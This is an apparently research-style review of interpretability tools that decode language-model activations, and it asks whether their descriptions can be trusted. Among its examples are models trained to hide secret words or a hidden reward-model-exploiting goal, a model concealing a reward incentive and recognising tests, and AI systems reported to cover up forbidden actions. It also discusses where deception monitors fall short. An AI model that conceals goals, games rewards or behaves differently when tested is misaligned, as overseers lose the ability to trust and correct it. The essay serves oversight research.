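Researchers can write question-and-answer data only about properties they know how to plant or label. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) avoids this limit by training on web text split into a beginning, a middle and an end. An encoder compresses the target model's activations into a list of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. A decoder then uses those concepts to predict the end of the passage. The decoder gets information about the activations only through this list, so a user can look up which concepts an answer depended on.

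The decoder learns to predict the text that actually came next, which isn't always what the target would have written. Training it on the target's own predictions instead worked slightly worse.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) judge a description of an activation by how closely a second network can rebuild the activation from it. They start with two copies of the target model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs an activation. During training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and those that lead to the closest reconstructions are made more probable. The reconstructor is trained at the same time.

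The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

For example, if the variance is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. Always guessing the average activation would score 0.

A description does not have to be readable to score well, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbaliser for changing too much from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the score only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on their meaning rather than on a hidden code.

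For the summaries, Claude was told to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the descriptions sound like inner monologue partly because of this step. A first-person description is therefore no evidence that the target has an inner voice.

The interpreter in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) produces no text at all. It learns what the target's activations typically look like by removing noise from them:

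noisy activation = (1 − *t*) × original + *t* × noise

Here *t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy activation and *t*, and must output the noise minus the original activation. For example, if a single number in the activation is originally 2, the noise is −1 and *t* is 0.25, then the noisy value is 1.25 and the right output is −3. Subtracting 0.25 × (−3) from 1.25 recovers the original 2. To generate a new activation, researchers start from pure noise and repeat this correction in small steps.

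Such a model could help researchers check whether an activation they have edited still looks like one the target would produce, but they can't use it to learn what an activation means.

| Interpreter | What it learns to do | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA, Activation Oracles | Answer questions whose answers the trainers know | An answer |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Predict text from a few active concepts | A prediction or answer, with the concepts behind it |
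| Natural language autoencoders | Describe an activation so that another network can rebuild it | A description |
| Generative model of activations | Remove noise from activations | Artificial activations |

The generative model is most like the self-supervised brain models because it learns only from the recorded numbers, by restoring a damaged part of them. Natural language autoencoders also learn to reproduce their input, but they need written summaries to begin training.

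### Secrets that a model has learned to keep

Researchers can test an interpreter by training a target to hide something and checking whether the interpreter finds it. Karvonen and colleagues used three sets of such targets from earlier research. In the first set, called Taboo, 20 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In the second, other versions of Gemma had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. In the third, a larger model received an instruction in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and followed the instruction without revealing it.

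The oracle was trained only on activations from the original models, not from versions with a secret. It received activations from prompts that asked for the secret and got harmless replies.

| Secret | Activation Oracle | Best earlier method that used activations |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |

The oracle also beat the earlier methods at finding the user's gender, even though those methods used pipelines tuned by hand for each task and the oracle needed only one question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The oracle still got the Taboo word wrong about four times in five.

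The oracle matched or beat methods without access to activations on only two of the three tasks. The best of those methods simply had the target continue a message in the user's voice that began with words like "The secret is".

Karvonen and colleagues write that nobody could recover any of these secrets from the prompt alone. That seems wrong for the encoded instruction, because any programmer can decode base64. The Taboo words never appear in the prompt, so they are better evidence that the oracle gets information from the activations.

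Another test used six models trained to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage dangerous sports. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. It had not been trained on such differences, but an automated investigator using its answers scored an average of 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. An earlier method scored the same after researchers had tuned it for each task on about 100 responses. Most of the models behaved normally on other subjects, so it is unclear whether a higher score was possible.

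More varied training data helped with unfamiliar tasks. Karvonen and colleagues compared four training mixtures, and the fullest did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. When they held the number of examples at 400,000 on one model, replacing some of the questions with text prediction still improved most results, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data.

### Reading the activations or reading the text

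Suppose an activation comes from the end of the sentence "The film wasted two hours of my life". An oracle might reconstruct the sentence from the activation and then judge it as a reader would, which researchers call text inversion. It would correctly answer that the review is negative, but a person who had the sentence would learn nothing new about the target model.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether these methods reveal anything about the target model that isn't already available from its input. A test called PersonaQA checks this by teaching a model facts about invented people, such as that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. The prompt then contains only the person's name, so the text gives no clue to the answer.

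On the original PersonaQA test, LatentQA models did slightly better than chance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people. When used as oracles, the open models got about 5 per cent of the answers right without training and about 14 per cent with the full training mixture. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent right, although varying its training data made no clear difference.

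The activations give the oracles a little information that isn't in the prompt. But the targets answered more than 80 per cent of the open questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly, so for facts that a model isn't hiding, asking it works far better than reading its activations with these oracles. The low scores may also partly reflect how the targets store the facts, since their accuracy fell to near chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions.

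Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but possible to answer from the target's activations on those words. For example, the question might be why the target is about to abandon an approach.

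Bauer and colleagues also used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained the text-prediction task on the target's own writing, and doubled the strength of the added activations. On AObench, their set of tests, scores adjusted for guessing rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Changing only the question-and-answer data raised them to 0.310. They call the gains in capability marginal and say the bigger benefit is that the oracle is easier to use.

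Sonnet judges whether a question is hard to answer from the text, but a better check is to give the question to a reader that has the text and no activations. Bauer and colleagues did this for questions about why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. With only the last activation, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. This suggests that the activations helped, though 2.10 is still a poor score.

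Other comparisons are less favourable. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks about written reasoning, but the oracles never beat simple linear probes. They add that in many settings a person can get the same insight by reading the target's reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect when a model was making things up, but that simple prompting also worked well.

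Fraser-Taliente and colleagues track the training of their autoencoders with tests such as whether a description reveals a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. They acknowledge that a language model with the full conversation would probably do well on all of these tests. The tests can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another, but not that the task requires an autoencoder.

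Scores can also make an oracle look worse than it is. On questions about whether the target was flattering its user, the original oracle was right half the time, the same as chance, because it usually answered "No". But if a researcher picked one flattering reply and one that wasn't, the oracle would give "Yes" a higher probability for the flattering one about 83 per cent of the time.

*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its researchers left LatentQA out of a comparison because they couldn't reproduce it from the released code and trained model, and a broken copy would have made their own method look better. The failure doesn't affect the LatentQA dataset, which other groups have used successfully.

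### Invented details

Interpreters often make false statements. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle will usually give an answer even when it has little evidence for one, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

A question can make this worse by suggesting an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. It replied with an unrelated explanation of why brand names are memorable. Rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 percentage points. The researchers trust unprompted descriptions more, because if a description mentions Russian when nobody asked about languages, the question can't have prompted a guess.

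Unprompted descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their autoencoder the activations from a passage about Korean historical records. It correctly identified the subject, the records of the Joseon dynasty, but also named a source that the passage didn't mention. Errors like this were typical, since claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least loosely related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

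When the researchers ran the autoencoder on each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared in several of the resulting descriptions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Bauer and colleagues use repetition similarly with Activation Oracles. They ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the Taboo words, in a version of the task that used one activation at a time, 46.6 per cent of answers were correct without this filter. With it, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. In 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 correct answers along with most of the wrong ones. The filter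 can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

The researchers' new training questions at first caused the oracle to hallucinate more, because it made more specific claims. Later changes raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent, but the researchers say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

All these checks test claims that someone can compare with a text or a planted secret. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the target model is computing, and no text records the right answers to check them against.

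### Changing the description and watching the model

Researchers can test some of those claims by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already preparing the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added the difference at high enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other endings made little sense.

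A second experiment makes it less plausible that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more probable. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

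Other evidence can also support a description. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions helped the researchers find these examples, though they didn't explain how the model had learned the habit.

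### Signs that a model recognises a test

A safety test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the autoencoder describe the activations at those tokens, and counted the response as showing such signs if any description referred to a test.

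By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses showed recognition of a test in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Dubach gives figures of 26 per cent for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations with Claude.

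The measure is very sensitive because it counts a response when any of 50 descriptions qualifies. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5 per cent of responses would count. The researchers used the same rule for ordinary sessions, so the comparison with those sessions allows for this, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model expects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare one situation with another.

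Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. The measure rose when a direction associated with being tested was added to the model's activations, and fell when that direction was subtracted.

These results show that the measure responds to test-like prompts, but a prompt can look like a test without the model treating it as one. One description counted as recognition was "Consistent with swebench task format". A verbaliser could produce that by recovering the prompt's format from the activation, even if the target model made no use of the format. The experiments with added directions are stronger evidence because they leave the prompt unchanged. But the direction came from a prompt containing a statement that the model was being tested, so a description might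 only reflect those words. Descriptions alone can't show whether the model would have acted differently without the recognition, which is what matters for safety.

### Finding a hidden goal

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this. An automated investigator succeeded if it found that the model had learned of these biases as an established phenomenon.

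Investigators using the new autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders didn't help because they found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that links them. Dubach reports that investigators using the new tool succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, though this was four to five times the rate of the alternatives.

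Investigators who could search only the original collection of documents did well, and adding the autoencoder didn't help. They searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The autoencoder is most useful to someone who can't search the training data.

The autoencoder's verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so it may have mentioned reward models because it had also learned about the Oxford study, and not because of the activation it received. Autoencoders trained on a later layer provide evidence against this, since they mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although they presumably started with the same knowledge. Researchers could test this directly by giving the verbaliser activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the Oxford study as often, the information would be coming from the verbaliser itself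 and not from the activations.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its main aim. The team had been trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with broader studies of how models think and generalise.

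One reason is that people can learn less from what the newest models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led to this behavior.

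Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because people can learn less than before from a model's writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use their autoencoders in future pre-release checks for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. But they advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the descriptions.

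Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

The new tools don't provide everything the older programme sought. Karvonen and colleagues describe their oracle as a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their autoencoders describe what an activation contains at one point, not the algorithm that produced it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe the change between an earlier layer and a later one. That would be closer to describing a computation, but different computations can produce the same change.

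The computation required also limits what these tools can monitor. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and long tasks by AI agents can exceed that. Sampling only a few tokens can miss a brief sign of a problem. In one safety test, the autoencoder's descriptions of 50 random tokens revealed that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in fewer responses than the model's own written output did.

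Reading every token wouldn't catch information that a verbaliser can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. People can check a false alarm against the text or with another tool, but nothing prompts them to check when a description leaves something out.

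## Which lessons carry over from brain models to AI interpreters

Neuroscientists have been finding out for years how much a good prediction score can hide, and their experience may help AI researchers to judge interpreters. The argument from one field to the other goes like this:

1. Brain models and activation-trained interpreters both learn from a system's internal activity.
2. Researchers judge both mainly by how well they predict.
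3. In brain models, good prediction hasn't been enough to establish a mechanism.
4. So a good score may not be enough to establish what an AI model is computing.

The first premise is true but slightly imprecise. A natural language autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, much as OmniMouse learns to fill in hidden neural activity. An Activation Oracle learns from questions with known answers, so it is more like POYO, the decoder trained on behaviour.

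The second premise needs a qualification. An autoencoder's verbaliser describes the same activation that the reconstructor has to rebuild, so the score measures how much of the activation can be recovered from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can score well by identifying an activation, without being right about what the activation does. Their example description has two parts: the activation occurs on words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't lower the score, and a description with a false second part could score just as well.

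*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a released autoencoder for this weakness. The reconstructor picked the correct description of an activation over a description from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it picked the original only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is compatible with guessing given that there were 35 comparisons. However, the test treated the verbaliser's descriptions as true, and they often contain false claims. Replacing one false claim with another would pull the result towards 50 per cent.

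The descriptions could also contain a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such codes consistently developed in an artificial setting with known right answers. Denamganaï found no sign of one in the released autoencoder, since rewording its descriptions hardly affected the match.

Results from brain models support the third premise, but whether this matters for AI depends on why accurate prediction did not reveal mechanism. The problem would largely disappear in an AI model if its only cause were that neuroscientists can record so few neurons, but some of the causes are unrelated to missing data. For example, larger versions of LFADS predicted firing rates better while their internal activity matched the true system less well.

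*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found something similar in autoencoders for the language model Qwen3-8B. In the first 100 training steps, the descriptions improved on every test. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for telling when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. Training rewards including whatever information helps rebuild the activation, which isn't always the information an investigator wants.

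### What is easier in an AI model

An AI model has no unrecorded neurons and no recording noise, and software can change one number inside it while leaving the rest alone. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model represented Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An electrode in a monkey's cortex can't make such a precise change because its current spreads to surrounding neurons.

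Experiments on AI models are also cheap. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. A full investigation of one behaviour costs about two dollars. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

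Planted secrets also give AI researchers known answers to check an interpreter against. Neuroscientists have far less control over what a mouse's brain contains.

These advantages give good reason to expect faster progress than in neuroscience, but interpreters don't use all of them. Most read one layer, so they miss information at other layers, much as a brain model misses the activity of unrecorded neurons. In six models with a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found that their standard autoencoder revealed the word more reliably when they gave it activations from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. Unlike neuroscientists, they could fix this by reading more layers, and a version that reads 28 layers did better.

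Even complete access to a network may not be enough to understand it. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscientists increasingly building models to predict, while machine-learning researchers use neuroscience's methods to look for causes. The essay warns that these methods work poorly on complex systems, whether brains or artificial networks. In the worst case, fully understanding a circuit requires silencing every possible combination of its units. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real networks may be much easier to understand, but the essay also cites cases in which an intervention linked part of a network to a function it didn't perform.

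### Fluent descriptions and guessable answers

Interpreters are more likely to mislead than brain models are, for two reasons. First, an interpreter outputs sentences that sound like an explanation, while a brain model typically outputs a predicted firing rate, which few people would mistake for one. Second, Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic's announcement of its autoencoders used the phrase "turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is bolder than any description in the technical paper, and that non-specialists are more likely to read the announcement.

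The other problem is that an interpreter is itself a language model, so it can often guess the answer from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests this with simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Interpreters trained on LatentQA data got 64 per cent right with one language model and 61 per cent with another. The same two language models got 64 and 68 per cent right when given only the text.

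In another experiment, the researchers taught an interpreter facts about invented people that the target model had never learned. When the target processed one of their names, the interpreter often gave the facts it had learned itself. The interpreter scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the question, although the target's activations contained none of these facts.

### A mouse's view in plain English

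The closest brain counterpart to these interpreters comes from *Can neurons speak?* (Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues, 2026), which turned spikes from the brains of mice watching films and photographs into English sentences. It used LLaVA, an existing model that describes pictures. LLaVA converts a picture into 576 lists of numbers, one for each patch, and its language part then writes a sentence from them. The team trained a network to predict those lists from a sixth of a second of spikes, and gave the language part the predictions in place of the real lists. The language part had no training on brain data.

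Some of the sentences were strikingly good. For a photograph that the team had kept out of training, the output was "a tiger walking through the grass". To score the sentences, the team measured how close their meaning was to that of a reference caption, where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated:

| Each sentence compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The caption of the photograph the mouse saw | 0.282 |
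| The caption of another unseen photograph | 0.222 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.087 |

About 70 per cent of the improvement over unrelated sentences would therefore have come from writing the sort of sentence that suits any of these photographs. The remainder is statistically significant, so the spikes carried some information about the picture, but much less than the fluent output suggests. The sentence generated for one picture of an elk, "a black bird with a white wing flying in the air", scored 0.33, which is above the average for correct pairings.

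As a further control, the team used neurons from the hippocampus, which isn't a visual area. The sentences never beat a random caption, no matter how many of these neurons the team used.

The team also compared three types of inhibitory neuron. On a frame where the output from two types mentioned a parked car, the output from the third, VIP cells, described a dark room with a single light. This difference may reflect the small number of VIP cells rather than a role in representing lighting. The team had only 33 of them, and in their tests the visual areas needed between about 30 and 100 neurons before the sentences beat a random caption. LLaVA may produce "a dark room" when it receives very little information. Running the analysis on random sets of 33 neurons of the other two types would help to test this explanation. The VIP cells also came from different mice than the others. Marin-Llobet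 and colleagues call the finding tentative and say that a claim about mechanism would need experiments on the circuit.

The design limits what the sentences can describe. Even if the neurons were signalling that the mouse was about to run, LLaVA would describe a scene. Natural language autoencoders have a similar bias, because their training begins with summaries of text.

### Five checks

The brain record suggests five checks for interpreters:

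| Check | Why the brain record recommends it |
|---|---|
| Try new kinds of input | Early models of mouse vision, trained on natural films, struggled with artificial patterns |
| Compare with a reader that has only the text | A table of average responses did as well as or better than many of the networks that forecast zebrafish activity |
| Alter the activations | Two image networks predicted monkey neurons about equally well but differed greatly at controlling them |
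| Compare separately trained interpreters | Fly models with the same wiring and nearly the same error detected motion in different ways |
| Confirm the finding with another method | The rule that neurons with similar features tend to connect needed an electron microscope to establish |

The text-only comparison is the cheapest, but its result is easy to misread. Suppose researchers ask an interpreter 1,000 questions about a target model, each with three possible answers, and it gets 90 per cent right. A language model that sees only the target's text gets 85 per cent. If the text gives away the answers to 900 of the questions, the same totals could arise in very different ways:

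| | Right when the text gives the answer (of 900) | Right when it doesn't (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, interpreter | 815 | 85 | 900 |
| Case A, text-only reader | 815 | 35 | 850 |
| Case B, interpreter | 865 | 35 | 900 |
| Case B, text-only reader | 815 | 35 | 850 |

In case A, the interpreter gets a great deal from the activations, since it answers 85 questions on which the text-only reader is practically guessing. In case B, the interpreter is also guessing on those questions but is better at answering the easy ones. The headline score is 90 per cent in both cases. Denamganaï makes the general point that a monitor reading activations can't outperform one reading the transcript on claims that the transcript settles, so the claims that the transcript leaves open need a separate score. The number of questions also matters, because a gap of five points could easily be chance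 with 100 questions instead of 1,000.

Even case A wouldn't show that the target model uses the information.

Real comparisons have given mixed results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Sometimes Opus could consult an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

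The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. Among the edits that did change behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This is the most worrying result so far for anyone who wants explanations from interpreters. It isn't final, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, and better tools might find links that these missed.

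Bazzani and Mossing got a more favourable result. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions seem to have brought out knowledge that Qwen3-8B couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. The descriptions are therefore useful for learning what Qwen3-8B has picked up about a writer, but Opus is the better choice for identifying the writer's native language. A text-only baseline should use the strongest model available, since an interpreter may otherwise look useful only because the baseline was weak.

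### How far researchers have taken the other checks

Researchers have tested interpreters on new inputs mainly by applying them to altered copies of the model they were trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on 12 models that had each learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the right word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Models hiding different words received the same user message, so the interpreter couldn't have found the word by reconstructing that message. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can also be reused on lightly retrained models. The autoencoders detected models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned better than a method without access to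 activations did, but not as well as the best methods.

All these models had planted secrets, which may be unusually easy to find. A hidden word stands out because nothing in the prompt mentions it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that this is why the same kinds of tool help with planted secrets but have so far not helped with behaviour that arose naturally. Moving to natural behaviour is therefore a harder test than moving to another planted secret.

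Researchers can check a description of an activation by altering the activation. The description should change to match, and so should the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing tested the effect on descriptions by adding directions for 58 concepts to a model's activations and looking for those concepts in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by editing descriptions. In one case, they changed "reward" to "penalty" and the model gave more odd numbers. In a convincing test, researchers would predict both effects of a single change before making it.

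Such tests also need controls. In *VERS* (2026), researchers edited descriptions of a model's state while it reasoned, to try to change whether its next paragraph began with doubt. Large control edits also reduced doubt, so the researchers had to use small ones. A successful edit can also be interpreted in more than one way. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation in the reward experiment influenced the model's choice, but say that this doesn't make it a belief about rewards. The edit might have worked much like adding a sentence to the prompt.

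Comparing separately trained interpreters has produced the clearest warning about scores. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained one autoencoder in the normal way and another that started from deliberately false descriptions:

| Starting descriptions | Reconstruction score | Claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

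The two autoencoders have almost equal reconstruction scores, though one makes about eleven times as many true claims as the other. This may be because even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. The target was a small model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate (64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme are true), but its reconstruction score is lower, at 0.61.

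This experiment doesn't show how often two normally trained interpreters would disagree. To find out, researchers could give the same activations to several interpreters with different starting data and count the claims they share. That would be a stronger check than Bauer and colleagues' method of asking one interpreter the same question ten times.

The last check, confirmation by another method, has worked in several cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on it. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model affect its output, supported this account.

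Such confirmations may make the descriptions seem more useful than they were. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave older Claude models a summary of the behaviour in each of four puzzles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had studied, including this one, and asked them to guess the cause. The models' first three guesses included the published cause at least 60 per cent of the time. An investigator could have thought of these causes without an autoencoder, but would still have needed experiments to choose between them.

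### Does a monitor need to explain anything?

One could object that this standard is too demanding for a monitor. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't explain the fire, and users may similarly not care how an interpreter detects a model's deception as long as it does so reliably.

This is right as long as conditions stay the same, just as a good forecast of brain activity may be all that a device for Parkinson's disease needs. The Transmitter illustrates what can go wrong when conditions change with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's and can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use the headaches to predict which patients are improving. If doctors then treated the headaches, the patients would still be improving, but the algorithm would no longer detect it. Predictions based on the drug's effect on dopamine would still work. On this view, a causal explanation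 is a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes.

AI monitors will face changes like this regularly, because developers keep releasing new models and retraining old ones. If most examples of deception in a monitor's training data come from safety tests, the monitor might learn to detect that a model has recognised a test. It would do very well on further tests but miss a model that deceives a real user.

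Testing the monitor in real use would reveal this only if someone knew when the model was being deceptive. Šekrst and Geld observe that researchers can check only against hidden goals they planted themselves. A monitor's users don't need a full account of the model's mechanism, but they need evidence that the alarm depends on the deception itself and not on something that usually accompanies it. The most direct way to get that evidence is to separate the two deliberately, by planting deception outside tests and including honest behaviour inside them.
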